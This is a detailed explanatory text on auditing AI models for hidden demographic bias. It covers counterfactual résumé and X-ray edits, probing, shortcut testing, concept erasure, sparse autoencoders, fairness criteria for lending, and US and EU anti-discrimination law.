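Some edits produce implausible applications. One of Arcuschin and colleagues' loan applications combined the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu religious affiliation, and a man's name on a résumé from a women's college would be just as odd. A model may react to the odd combination itself, so its response is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

Mistakes in an experiment's design can also look like bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than the others, but the two groups had different applications in that part of the experiment. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording almost disappeared.

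The most serious problem with using name changes to detect a hidden proxy is that every other clue to gender stays in place. Suppose a model subtracts 4 points for a career gap and adds 1 point for a woman's name. If 40% of women and 10% of men have a gap, as in the earlier example, the gap lowers women's average score by 1.2 points more than men's. Women therefore score 0.2 points lower on average, but a paired test of names would show the model favouring women by 1 point.

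The auditor can test the career gap in the same way, by adding it to some résumés and removing it from others. This would reveal the 4-point effect, but the auditor would need data on real applicants to show that the gap is related to gender. Weak clues are even harder to test, because each of the 100 in the earlier model changes a score by only half a point. To reproduce the 5-point difference between an average woman and an average man, the auditor would have to change ten clues at once, and would first need to know which features are clues.

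Ordinary text can contain such clues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites studies in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and could identify applicants' demographic groups from the prose of résumés without names. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tests clues like these by taking 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and changing only a final section of additional information, which refers to an ethnic or cultural background explicitly, through community activities or more subtly. Even the languages the applicant speaks stay the same. An auditor could test for gender bias in the same way by changing the volunteer work or hobbies listed.

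Outcome audits can reveal disparities that a test of names would miss. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real applications and compared how often various models gave women and men an above-median score. For the language models, the lower rate was between 85% and 99.7% of the higher one. Changing names could not have detected these differences, because the applications contained none. However, some of the differences may reflect qualifications. The researchers also work for Eightfold, which was comparing the language models with its own product.

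### Editing images

Images have no name to change, so an auditor needs a generative model to make a patient look older or more typically male. The 2023 study of medical images in which an expert panel examined collarbone height used a version of this method. The researchers used a generator to alter one visible feature of an X-ray at a time and observed how a classifier's prediction of race changed.

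Image edits made by a generative model are harder to trust than edits to text. The generator learns from real X-rays what older patients look like, and older patients are more often ill. When it makes a chest look older, it may also add faint signs of disease. If a diagnostic model then reports an effusion, the auditor can't tell whether the model relied on age or correctly responded to a change in the lungs. A radiologist could check the edited images for signs of disease, but might not see every change that affects the model.

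## Probing and altering what the model represents

An auditor who can see inside a model can avoid the problems of edited images by changing the model's internal representation of age instead of the X-ray. The auditor first needs to find out whether the model encodes age.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a small model that predicts an attribute from another model's internal representation. To train one for age, the auditor runs X-rays of patients of known age through the finished network and saves the numbers that one layer produces for each image. The network itself stays fixed. If h is this list of numbers, a linear probe predicts

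age = w · h + c

where the auditor chooses the weights w and the constant c to minimise the squared error. The auditor then measures the error on new patients. For gender, the probe is usually a logistic regression, and its AUC measures how well it separates women from men.

Brown and colleagues trained a probe like this on their effusion networks, and its age predictions were off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion networks therefore encoded some information about age, but far less than an X-ray contains.

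A successful probe shows that a model encodes an attribute such as age, but not that the model uses it. Suppose two models reduce each X-ray to the same two numbers, h₁ for the amount of fluid and h₂ for signs of age. One model scores effusion as 3h₁ and the other as 3h₁ + h₂. A probe would predict age equally well from both, although only the second model's score depends on h₂.

Elazar and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Amnesic Probing* that a probe's accuracy is not evidence for or against the model using the probed information. They add that probes can sometimes beat chance even when that information is meaningless noise. Achara and colleagues cite a study of synthetic brain scans in which networks did not use all the signals they encoded.

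### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues test for use by training many versions of a model that encode age to different degrees, then checking whether the versions that encode it more strongly are less fair. For effusion, the method, which they call ShorT, has five steps:

1. **Add an age-prediction head.** Two sets of output layers, called heads, share one network. One head predicts effusion and the other predicts age.
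2. **Scale the age head's gradient.** In each training step, the shared layers' parameters θ change according to θ ← θ − η(∇L_effusion + λ∇L_age), where η is the learning rate and each L is one head's error. A positive λ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly. A negative λ pushes them to remove information that the age head could use. With λ = 0, the result is an ordinary effusion model.
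3. **Measure encoding.** The researchers freeze the shared layers, train a new linear probe for age, and record its average error in years.
4. **Measure unfairness.** They fit one curve for how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age among patients with effusion, and another for patients without it. Unfairness, s, is the average steepness of the two curves. Over a decade, the odds of a positive prediction change by a factor of about e^(10s), so s = 0.02 means a change of 22%.
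5. **Correlate the two.** They repeat this for 25 values of λ with five random starting points each, which gives 125 models. They discard models with an AUC below 0.8 and calculate the rank correlation, ρ, between the probe's error and unfairness.

The researchers ran the test on the original chest X-rays, on the version with a strengthened link between age and effusion, and on a balanced version in which patients with and without effusion had almost the same average age.

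| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Average change in odds per decade | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 12% | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Strengthened age link | 11.2 years | 49% | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | 0.1 years | 2% | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

When there is a shortcut, ρ is negative because encoding age more strongly both lowers the probe's error and makes the model less fair. The results therefore indicate a shortcut in the original data, a much stronger one in the data with the strengthened link, and none in the balanced data. The effect in the original data is weak, since a ρ of −0.224 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the models' fairness ranks.

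How strongly a model encoded age predicted its unfairness poorly across datasets. Among models whose probes were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, the disparity averaged 1.6% per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47% per decade for those trained on the data with the strengthened link. An auditor who saw only the probe results would have rated these models about the same.

Making a model encode age less strongly can also make it less fair. Among models trained on the original data to detect any abnormality, those that encoded age more strongly were fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models made too little use of age.

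The test found no clear evidence of an age shortcut in the skin-condition model described earlier. A probe predicted age from the model's representations with an error of 9.6 years, compared with 13.3 for guessing the average, and the model's performance on acne differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was not significant (−0.177, p = 0.07). A weak shortcut is still possible, especially since the correlation was in the direction a shortcut would produce. The performance differences may also have arisen because acne looks different in older people or because older patients' labels were less accurate.

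The researchers define the effect of age as a shortcut only if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance, so a significant correlation is not enough. In the data with the strengthened link, reducing the encoding of age roughly halved unfairness and lowered performance only slightly, which fits the definition. In the original data, it improved fairness slightly but also reduced performance, so whether the effect counts as a shortcut depends on how much performance the user would give up.

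Brown and colleagues also applied the test to race, in models that detect an enlarged heart. The correlation was 0.469, which again indicates a shortcut. It is positive because they measured the encoding of race with an AUC, which rises as encoding gets stronger. Some of the models that encoded race less were fairer than the ordinary model and performed just as well.

The main drawback of shortcut testing is that it requires training many models. The three effusion experiments required 375, and an auditor would need the original training data and code as well as each patient's age. The method tests a way of training models rather than one finished model, and it does not measure how strong a shortcut is. In a check with artificial images, it detected all 50 strong shortcuts and raised 3 false alarms in 50 cases where a shortcut was unlikely, but these results are little evidence that it can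 detect weak shortcuts.

### Erasing an attribute from a finished model

Concept erasure is cheaper because it edits the representation of a model that already exists. The simplest version finds the direction from the average representation of younger patients to that of older patients. If u is this direction, scaled to length 1, the edited representation is

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The product h · u measures how far a representation lies along the direction, so the edit sets this product to zero for everyone. In the two-number example, the edit would set h₂ to zero, which would change the second model's scores but not the first's.

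Elazar and colleagues call this kind of test amnesic probing. As *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes it, the researcher checks four things, which for age would be:

1. The model encodes age.
2. The model does its task worse after the researcher removes age.
3. The loss is larger than the loss from removing the same amount of random information.
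4. Adding age back restores most of the performance.

The comparison with random information matters because any edit can disrupt a model. The original experiments removed information by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deleting the direction it used, and repeating this until no linear classifier could predict the attribute. This can delete many directions. According to the 2025 paper, newer methods should remove the target more precisely. One of them, LEACE, changes the representations as little as possible while making their average the same for every group. No linear classifier can then recover the attribute from the data used to fit the edit.

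Activation patching copies information from one input's representation into another's. An auditor could copy the gender component from a woman's application into a man's and see whether the decision changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, explains that amnesic probing tests the effect of removing information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

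Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the representations of chest X-rays, then trained new classifiers on the edited representations. The share of ill patients misclassified as healthy then varied less between age groups, which is evidence that the original classifiers had used demographic information. Because the researchers erased all three attributes at once, the result does not establish that age alone was responsible.

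### Telling a shortcut from shared biology

A loss of accuracy after erasure is ambiguous in medicine. Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Removing signs of age from a glaucoma model's representation could therefore stop it from classifying older people as ill because of their age, or it could remove real signs of glaucoma.

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Ritvij Sharma (2026) proposes a way to tell whether a loss comes from a shortcut or from shared biology. The auditor pairs each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years, so that age and sex are almost useless for predicting who is ill. The auditor then retrains a simple classifier on these patients, erases age and sex, and measures the loss again. The loss should disappear if a shortcut caused it and remain if shared biology did. Because any erasure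 causes some damage, the auditor also erases ages and sexes that have been shuffled between patients, and subtracts the average loss this causes.

Sharma tried this on six models, and erasure lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of model and task. The table gives the range for each task. "Extra loss" is the loss beyond what erasing shuffled attributes caused.

| Task | AUC lost, all patients | Extra loss, matched on age | Extra loss, matched on age and sex |
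|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA dataset | 0.032–0.090 | None | Too few patients |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K dataset | 0.008–0.022 | Up to 0.008 | Below 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart, chest X-rays | Up to 0.026 | 0.002–0.008 | Below 0.001 |
| Effusion, chest X-rays | 0.013–0.022 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

Sharma concludes that every loss came from a shortcut. In two of the tasks, an auditor who matched patients only on age would have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for a biological signal.

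The evidence against shared biology is weaker than it looks in the table, because the test can miss shared biology. When Sharma added some disease signal along the age direction in one eye model, the AUC lost on all patients rose from 0.022 to 0.081, but the extra loss after matching was only 0.004, below the 0.005 that Sharma considers the smallest reliable result. The PAPILA result also comes from only 79 pairs of eyes.

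Further training can strengthen a shortcut without changing overall accuracy. When Sharma fine-tuned one model on PAPILA, its AUC stayed the same, but its glaucoma scores for healthy eyes followed age nearly twice as closely as before.

### Moving gender to a neutral point

Setting a component to zero can damage a model if zero is far from the values it normally produces. Affine concept editing instead sets the component to the midpoint between two groups. Karvonen and Marks used it to reduce the race and gender bias that appeared when they made their hiring tests more realistic.

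They found the gender direction from short artificial texts about people with male or female names. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average representation from the other's. They also divided each number by its standard deviation, so that a few highly variable numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. If u is this direction and r₊ and r₋ are the two groups' averages, the midpoint is

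b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

and the edit changes any representation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose women's representations average 10 along the gender direction and men's average 4. The edit moves every representation to the midpoint, 7, so one at 9 moves back by 2 and one at 5 moves forward by 2. The parts of the representation at right angles to the direction stay the same. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit for race and gender at every layer and to every token, without retraining the model.

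The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Before the edit, the largest difference in the test with Meta's company description was 11 points. The edit also reduced the preference for candidates linked to historically Black colleges. The researchers had found the directions using names, not colleges, so the models seem to have represented race in much the same way whether they inferred it from a name or a college.

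The table shows the effect on general ability, measured with a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and on the share of all candidates the models chose to interview in the realistic test.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Interview rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
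| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to bias correction. But Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points, more than the largest racial difference in the paper's main results, so the edit probably changed other judgements too. In the simple test, where the models had shown little bias, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

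The edit provides evidence that the model uses gender information, which a probe cannot do. If a model treats a man and a woman with the same résumé differently, and the difference disappears when the auditor moves both representations to the midpoint along the gender direction, the difference depended on information along that direction. A stronger test would also move the representations along random directions, to check that the effect is specific to the gender direction.

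This approach could also detect proxies that a paired test of names leaves unchanged. An auditor could remove the names from real applications, apply the edit, and see whether women's scores rise or fall relative to men's. A career gap, a women's college and many weak clues might all affect the same direction, so the auditor would not need to identify each one. The college result supports this, but it concerned race, and nobody knows how well a direction found from names captures much weaker clues.

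Age would be harder to edit, because a direction that separates older from younger applicants would probably also reflect differences in experience. Using texts that describe people of different ages with the same experience might reduce this problem.

### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far require the auditor to choose an attribute in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's representation into many simpler features, which the auditor can then inspect for signs of gender or age. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a representation x from a small number of features:

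x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature for the current input, and b is a constant. There are far more features than numbers in x, but training penalises large values of f, so only a few features are active at a time. Many features respond to a single recognisable concept, such as female pronouns. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

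Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to remove gender from a classifier. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies, using representations from a small language model, Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either profession or gender.

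Their method, SHIFT, starts by estimating how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy. The effect of switching a feature off is roughly its strength multiplied by the gradient of the error with respect to that strength. The researchers refined this estimate by averaging gradients at several strengths. They found 67 influential features, inspected each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

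The table shows the results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. "Matches gender" is how often the classifier's prediction matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that does not use gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
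| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The improvement is strong evidence that the original classifier used the features the researchers removed. Retraining could have restored the reliance on gender, since gender still predicted every label, but the classifier's predictions continued to match gender only about 50% of the time. The researchers did not need examples of female professors or male nurses. They also tried the method on individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret hardly any of them.

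However, gender was an unusually easy target in this experiment because it predicted every training label and the researchers knew it was the problem when they judged the features. A proxy that slightly lowers some women's scores would have a much smaller effect on accuracy, so its features might not appear among the most influential ones.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tried SHIFT with autoencoders specialised in rare concepts. It used the balanced data, rather than human judgement, to choose the features most responsible for predicting gender. Again, removing features produced most of the improvement. But an auditor who has balanced data with gender labels can already detect the model's reliance on gender by comparing error rates.

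In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on larger models. They compared SHIFT with sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few selected features, and concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography only by how closely its representation matches a list of chosen concepts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, correct profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, correct profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
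|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Sparse probing | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |

SHIFT removed nearly all the reliance on gender in both models, but without retraining, the classifiers were much worse at identifying professions than the one based on Pythia. The deleted features may also have carried information about professions. With retraining, SHIFT did well, but the simpler methods came close or did slightly better in the worst group. Yin and colleagues also developed a faster way to select features, which took 107 seconds on the largest model, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting the features.

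### Results in medical language models

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders can find and remove hidden use of race by two Gemma-2 models. They ran hospital discharge notes through the models and trained a probe to predict the patient's race from the autoencoder's features. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Someone who read only a short label for this feature could have missed these associations.

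Labels can also be wrong for the auditor's purpose. A public database described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore relabelled the features using medical text. An auditor looking for proxies in résumés would need to relabel them using résumés.

To see whether the race feature affected answers, the researchers increased its strength while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

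The researchers pushed the feature to artificial levels and chose the strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so these figures do not measure how much the models normally use race. Removing the feature is a better test of normal use, and the effect of removing it depended on the task. When the researchers asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. That share fell to 46% after they removed the race feature, and to 64% when they instead told the model to avoid stereotypes.

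In more realistic tasks, removing race features hardly helped. The models assessed real patient notes for signs of a condition and decided whether patients in written scenarios should receive pain medication. Changing the stated race significantly affected the models' preference for "yes" or "no" in all five combinations of model and task, but removing seven to nine race features changed this preference by less than 3%. Instructing the models not to make assumptions about race significantly reduced the racial difference in four of the five combinations.

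Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be spread across many features in complex tasks and mixed with medical concepts. The stated race clearly affected the answers, but removing the chosen features had little effect, so most of race's influence did not depend on those features. An auditor who relied on removal alone might have concluded that the models did not use race. An auditor could make the same mistake with gender or age, particularly if the evidence comes from many weak clues.

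Karvonen and Marks explored whether these features could predict bias before it appeared. In simple tests, more race or gender features seemed to influence the answers of models that later favoured one group in realistic hiring tests. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because they tested few models and could have run the analysis in many ways.

### What an edit can miss or damage

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates edits by their completeness and selectivity. A complete edit removes all the information about the target, and a selective one leaves other information intact. An incomplete edit may lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model does not use gender, and an unselective one may lead them to attribute an effect to gender when something else caused it.

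Linear methods remove only what a linear classifier can find, so they can leave information behind. For example, a representation could contain a pair of numbers like the two inputs described earlier, which match for women and differ for men. Neither number's average differs between the groups, so LEACE removes nothing. Ritvij Sharma found that a small neural network could still predict age from eye images after linear erasure, even though linear checks suggested that the information was gone.

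A linear classifier that receives the edited representation directly cannot use the information that remains after an edit, but the later layers of a neural network can. An edit at one early layer is therefore weaker evidence than an edit at every layer.

Edits can also damage related concepts. In hiring, a direction that separates women from men may include experience in nursing or teaching, and removing it could lower the scores of applicants for whom that experience is relevant. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the race and gender components to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so they used the midpoint instead. A sparse autoencoder's features are narrower, but in Marks and colleagues' experiment, the autoencoders failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the representations, and a weak demographic signal could be in that part.

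All these edits need access to the model's internal representation, and usually to its weights. Karvonen and Marks could apply theirs to four open models but not to Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini, which had shown similar bias. An outside auditor would have to ask the developer of a closed model to run the test. Using sparse autoencoders also requires training one for each model, unless someone has already published one.

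Sharma also describes a simpler check for auditors who can see only a medical model's scores. They can measure how closely the scores follow age among healthy patients. Because none of these patients has the disease, differences in disease rates between age groups cannot explain a correlation. But a model that judges only the optic disc could still give older people higher scores if ageing makes a healthy eye look more like one with glaucoma.

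## Deciding whether a detected dependence is legitimate

An auditor can prove that a model's decisions vary with age without proving that anything is wrong. Length of credit history, for example, helps lenders predict who will repay, but it also reveals age, because a 22-year-old cannot have a 20-year history. A lender who uses it will tend to favour older applicants, but may lose useful information by dropping it.

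### One model, two explanations

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants under 30 and 1,000 aged 30 or over, and classes a credit history as long if it exceeds five years. The table gives two possible explanations of who repays.

| Applicants | Number | Repay, if history matters | Repay, if only age matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, short history | 800 | 87% | 85% |
| Younger, long history | 200 | 93% | 85% |
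| Older, short history | 200 | 87% | 95% |
| Older, long history | 800 | 93% | 95% |

In the third column, people with a long history repay more often at any age, perhaps because they have practice managing debt. In the last column, history makes no difference, and older people repay more often for some other reason, such as steadier incomes.

A lender who looks only at credit history can't tell these explanations apart. Either way, 93% of all applicants with a long history repay, compared with 87% of the others. If the lender accepts anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, it will accept 80% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones.

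The coefficient-shift test can separate the two explanations if the lender knows applicants' ages. Whichever explanation is right, someone still has to decide whether the lender may use history. Huang and Hooker point out that this decision involves a value judgement, because common fairness criteria can conflict.

### Allowing no dependence

The strictest criterion is that decisions should not depend on age at all. One version is demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across age groups. If the length of an applicant's credit history matters for repayment and the lender makes 1,000 loans, it would have to accept 300 younger applicants with short histories in place of 300 older ones with long histories, and the number of people who repay would fall from 930 to 912.

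This is hard to defend to the 300 older applicants, who lose their loans because of their age although they were more likely to repay. It may not help all 300 younger applicants either, since 39 of them would default and damage their credit records.

A supporter of parity could reply that a short credit history often reflects a lack of opportunity. Young people have had little time to build one, and lenders who reject them for this reason prevent them from doing so. Parity also does not rely on past repayment records, which may be biased. This reply is more persuasive for a small first loan than for a mortgage, where a default costs the borrower far more.

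Another version of the criterion would require removing every input that reveals age. That would exclude credit history, and possibly income, home ownership and years in a job. Sharma's suggested cap on the length of credit history is a compromise. With a cap of ten years, credit history would no longer distinguish a 55-year-old with a 30-year history from a 35-year-old with a ten-year one. It could still distinguish both from a 22-year-old, so the cap would do little for the youngest applicants.

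### Allowing dependence through justified factors

Conditional demographic parity allows groups to have different results if justified factors explain the difference. If R stands for these factors, the criterion is

P(accepted | older, R = r) = P(accepted | younger, R = r)

for every value r. If credit history is a justified factor, the lender passes, because it accepts everyone with a long history and rejects everyone else, whatever their age. If income is the only justified factor and both age groups have the same incomes, the lender fails.

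Huang and Hooker applied this criterion to the 34 Illinois car insurers, using race instead of age. They accounted for risk and location and found that every insurer charged $34 to $158 more a year in mostly non-white zip codes than in comparable white ones.

They also argue that a company should not pass just because an audit finds no statistically significant difference, since a small sample can miss a large one. Under their rule, a company passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than a tolerance set in advance. For example, with a tolerance of 3 percentage points, a company would pass if the confidence interval ran from −1 to 2 and fail if it ran from 4 to 8. An interval from −2 to 6 would mean the auditor needs more data.

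A causal version of the criterion looks at how age affects the decision. In this diagram, each arrow means that one thing affects the next:

- age → length of credit history → decision
- age → income → decision
- age → decision

The auditor judges which paths are acceptable and requires the effect along the others to be zero. Most people would reject the last path, in which the lender responds to age itself. To measure it, the auditor asks how the decision would change if an applicant's age changed while history and income stayed the same:

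θ = average of [Y(older, m) − Y(younger, m)]

Here Y is the decision and m is the applicant's credit history and income. In the example, θ is zero because the lender never looks at age. If income does not affect the decision, the whole 60-point difference in acceptance rates comes through credit history. Using credit history is easier to defend if it affects repayment than if it is only a proxy for age.

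The same reasoning applies to medicine, where age or sex can affect a diagnosis through a patient's health or through a doctor's prejudice. In *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference*, Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis propose a way to separate these paths when nobody has recorded the patient's true health. They use two sets of indirect measurements. One contains information that doctors may use, such as laboratory results, and the other contains information that should not directly affect the diagnosis, such as answers to a sleep survey. The method relies on assumptions about what affects what, but it includes checks that can reveal unsuitable measurements.

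The main weakness of both versions is that somebody has to choose the justified factors, and a company could include the proxies it wants to use. But the company must name them, so an auditor can check each one. To check credit history, the auditor would compare applicants of the same age. If 93% of younger applicants with a long history repay, compared with 87% of those with a short one, then history matters. If both figures are 85%, only age matters, and the lender's justification fails.

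A factor can pass this check and still be unfair. For example, a woman may have a short credit history because her family's loans were all in her husband's name. Even if the length of credit history predicts repayment among women, a model that uses it may underestimate how likely she is to repay.

### Allowing dependence that improves accuracy

A third criterion, which resembles Brown and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, accepts the dependence if it makes the model accurate enough to justify the unfairness. If the lender chose 1,000 applicants at random, 900 would repay, compared with 930 if it used credit history to choose them. The lender could argue that 30 fewer defaults justify the difference between age groups.

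However, the gain is 30 whichever explanation is true. If only age matters, the lender gains by treating people with short histories as if they were young. It rejects 200 older applicants who each have a 95% chance of repaying and accepts 200 younger ones who each have an 85% chance. Under a criterion based only on overall accuracy, this would count as legitimate.

The lender can answer this objection by measuring how much credit history improves predictions among people of the same age. If credit history is only a proxy for age, the improvement will disappear. The lender should also compare credit history with alternatives such as records of rent payments, which might predict repayment as well while revealing less about age. Sharma notes an argument that lenders need not adopt a fairer model if it fails to meet their "business objective". That standard is very low if lenders can define the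 objective however they like.

No calculation can determine how large a gain is enough. Yang and colleagues suggest that where an attribute is a direct cause of a disease, as sex is for breast cancer, a model should rely on it only as much as its true causal effect warrants. Where the effect is indirect, they leave the decision to whoever deploys the model. But a lender or hospital may not be the right judge, because much of the harm from a mistake falls on its applicants or patients.

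### Does the correlation hold elsewhere?

The transfer test can help show whether a correlation is a sound basis for decisions. The auditor applies the model, unchanged, to people from another place or period, then checks whether its predictions are still accurate and whether the differences between groups have changed.

Suppose the lender opens a branch in a city with many recent immigrants. A 50-year-old who has just arrived usually has a short credit history in the new country, so age and length of credit history are no longer correlated. The model predicts an 87% chance of repayment for these applicants. If repayment depends on credit history, this is right, but if it depends only on age, 95% of them will repay and the model will wrongly reject them.

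In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test on models trained with chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The 3,456 models covered every combination of:

- four tasks: detecting effusion, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, and identifying patients with no abnormality;
- four attributes: age, sex, race, and sex and race together;
- six training methods, most of them designed to make models fairer or less reliant on shortcuts;
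- 12 settings for each method and three random starting points.

In Boston, the rate at which models with standard training missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. The best fairness methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

The researchers then tested the models on five other datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For effusion and age, the models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. But for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50. Five of the 16 combinations had negative correlations, as mentioned earlier, and three more had positive correlations below 0.5, so fairness in Boston was a poor guide to fairness elsewhere in half of them.

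For example, a model trained on Californian X-rays was about equally likely to call ill women and ill men healthy in California, but in Boston the rate was 3.2 points higher for women. The error rate was higher in Boston than in California for both groups, by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men.

A developer often has to choose a model before seeing data from the places that will use it. The researchers compared eight ways of choosing a model using only Boston data, across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. On average, the model whose internal representation revealed least about the attribute had smaller gaps between groups at other sites than the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Askari and Golnari's later erasure experiment gives some further support for removing demographic information.

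A correlation can pass a transfer test and still be unfair. If employers in many countries have underpaid women, gender will help predict salaries in all of them. Some correlations that fail the test are still useful, because a disease may really be more common among older people in one region than in another. But a developer who has tested a model in only one place has little reason to promise that it will be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests on outside data at the time, and they recommend that hospitals keep monitoring results for each group.

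### When removing the signal does harm

Removing a demographic signal can harm a group whose risk is lower than that of other people with otherwise similar data. Without the signal, the model assigns everyone with similar data the same average risk, which is too high for that group.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, can overstate women's risk relative to men's. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 out of 10 in Broward County, Florida, reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with the same score. A judge who treated the score as equally serious for both would be too harsh on women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a COMPAS assessment that took account of gender, because doing so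 made it more accurate.

The Florida figures depend on police and court records. If police are less likely to arrest women who reoffend, the true difference in reoffending between women and men is smaller than the recorded one.

In medicine, making error rates more equal across groups can make risk estimates less reliable for some of them. Yang and colleagues studied models that identify patients with no abnormality. Models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex. If a model consistently underestimates one group's risk, doctors may undertreat that group.

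Removing a signal can also equalize error rates by making the model less accurate for the group it used to predict better. Developers should therefore check each group's calibration and error rates before and after the removal, not only the gap between groups.

### What US and EU law accept

US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (disadvantaging a group through a rule that looks neutral). EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The table summarises the main justifications.

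| Law | Using the attribute itself | Using a neutral factor with unequal effects |
|---|---|---|
| US employment, sex (Title VII) | Only if the job genuinely requires it | The factor must be job-related and a business necessity, and the employer may still lose if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative |
| US employment, age 40 and over (ADEA) | Only if the job genuinely requires it | The employer must have relied on a reasonable factor other than age |
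| US credit, age (ECOA) | Allowed in a statistically sound scoring system, but not to the disadvantage of applicants aged 62 or over | Disputed |
| EU employment, sex | Only if the job genuinely requires it, with a few other exceptions | The factor must be an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |
| EU employment, age | Also allowed as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim | The same test as for sex |

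A US lender that uses length of credit history is unlikely to break the law on disparate treatment unless it chose this input to exclude people of a certain age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act even allows some use of age itself. The unequal effect on younger applicants could be unlawful only if the Act covers disparate impact.

Federal agencies have stopped pursuing disparate impact. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission followed in August 2026.

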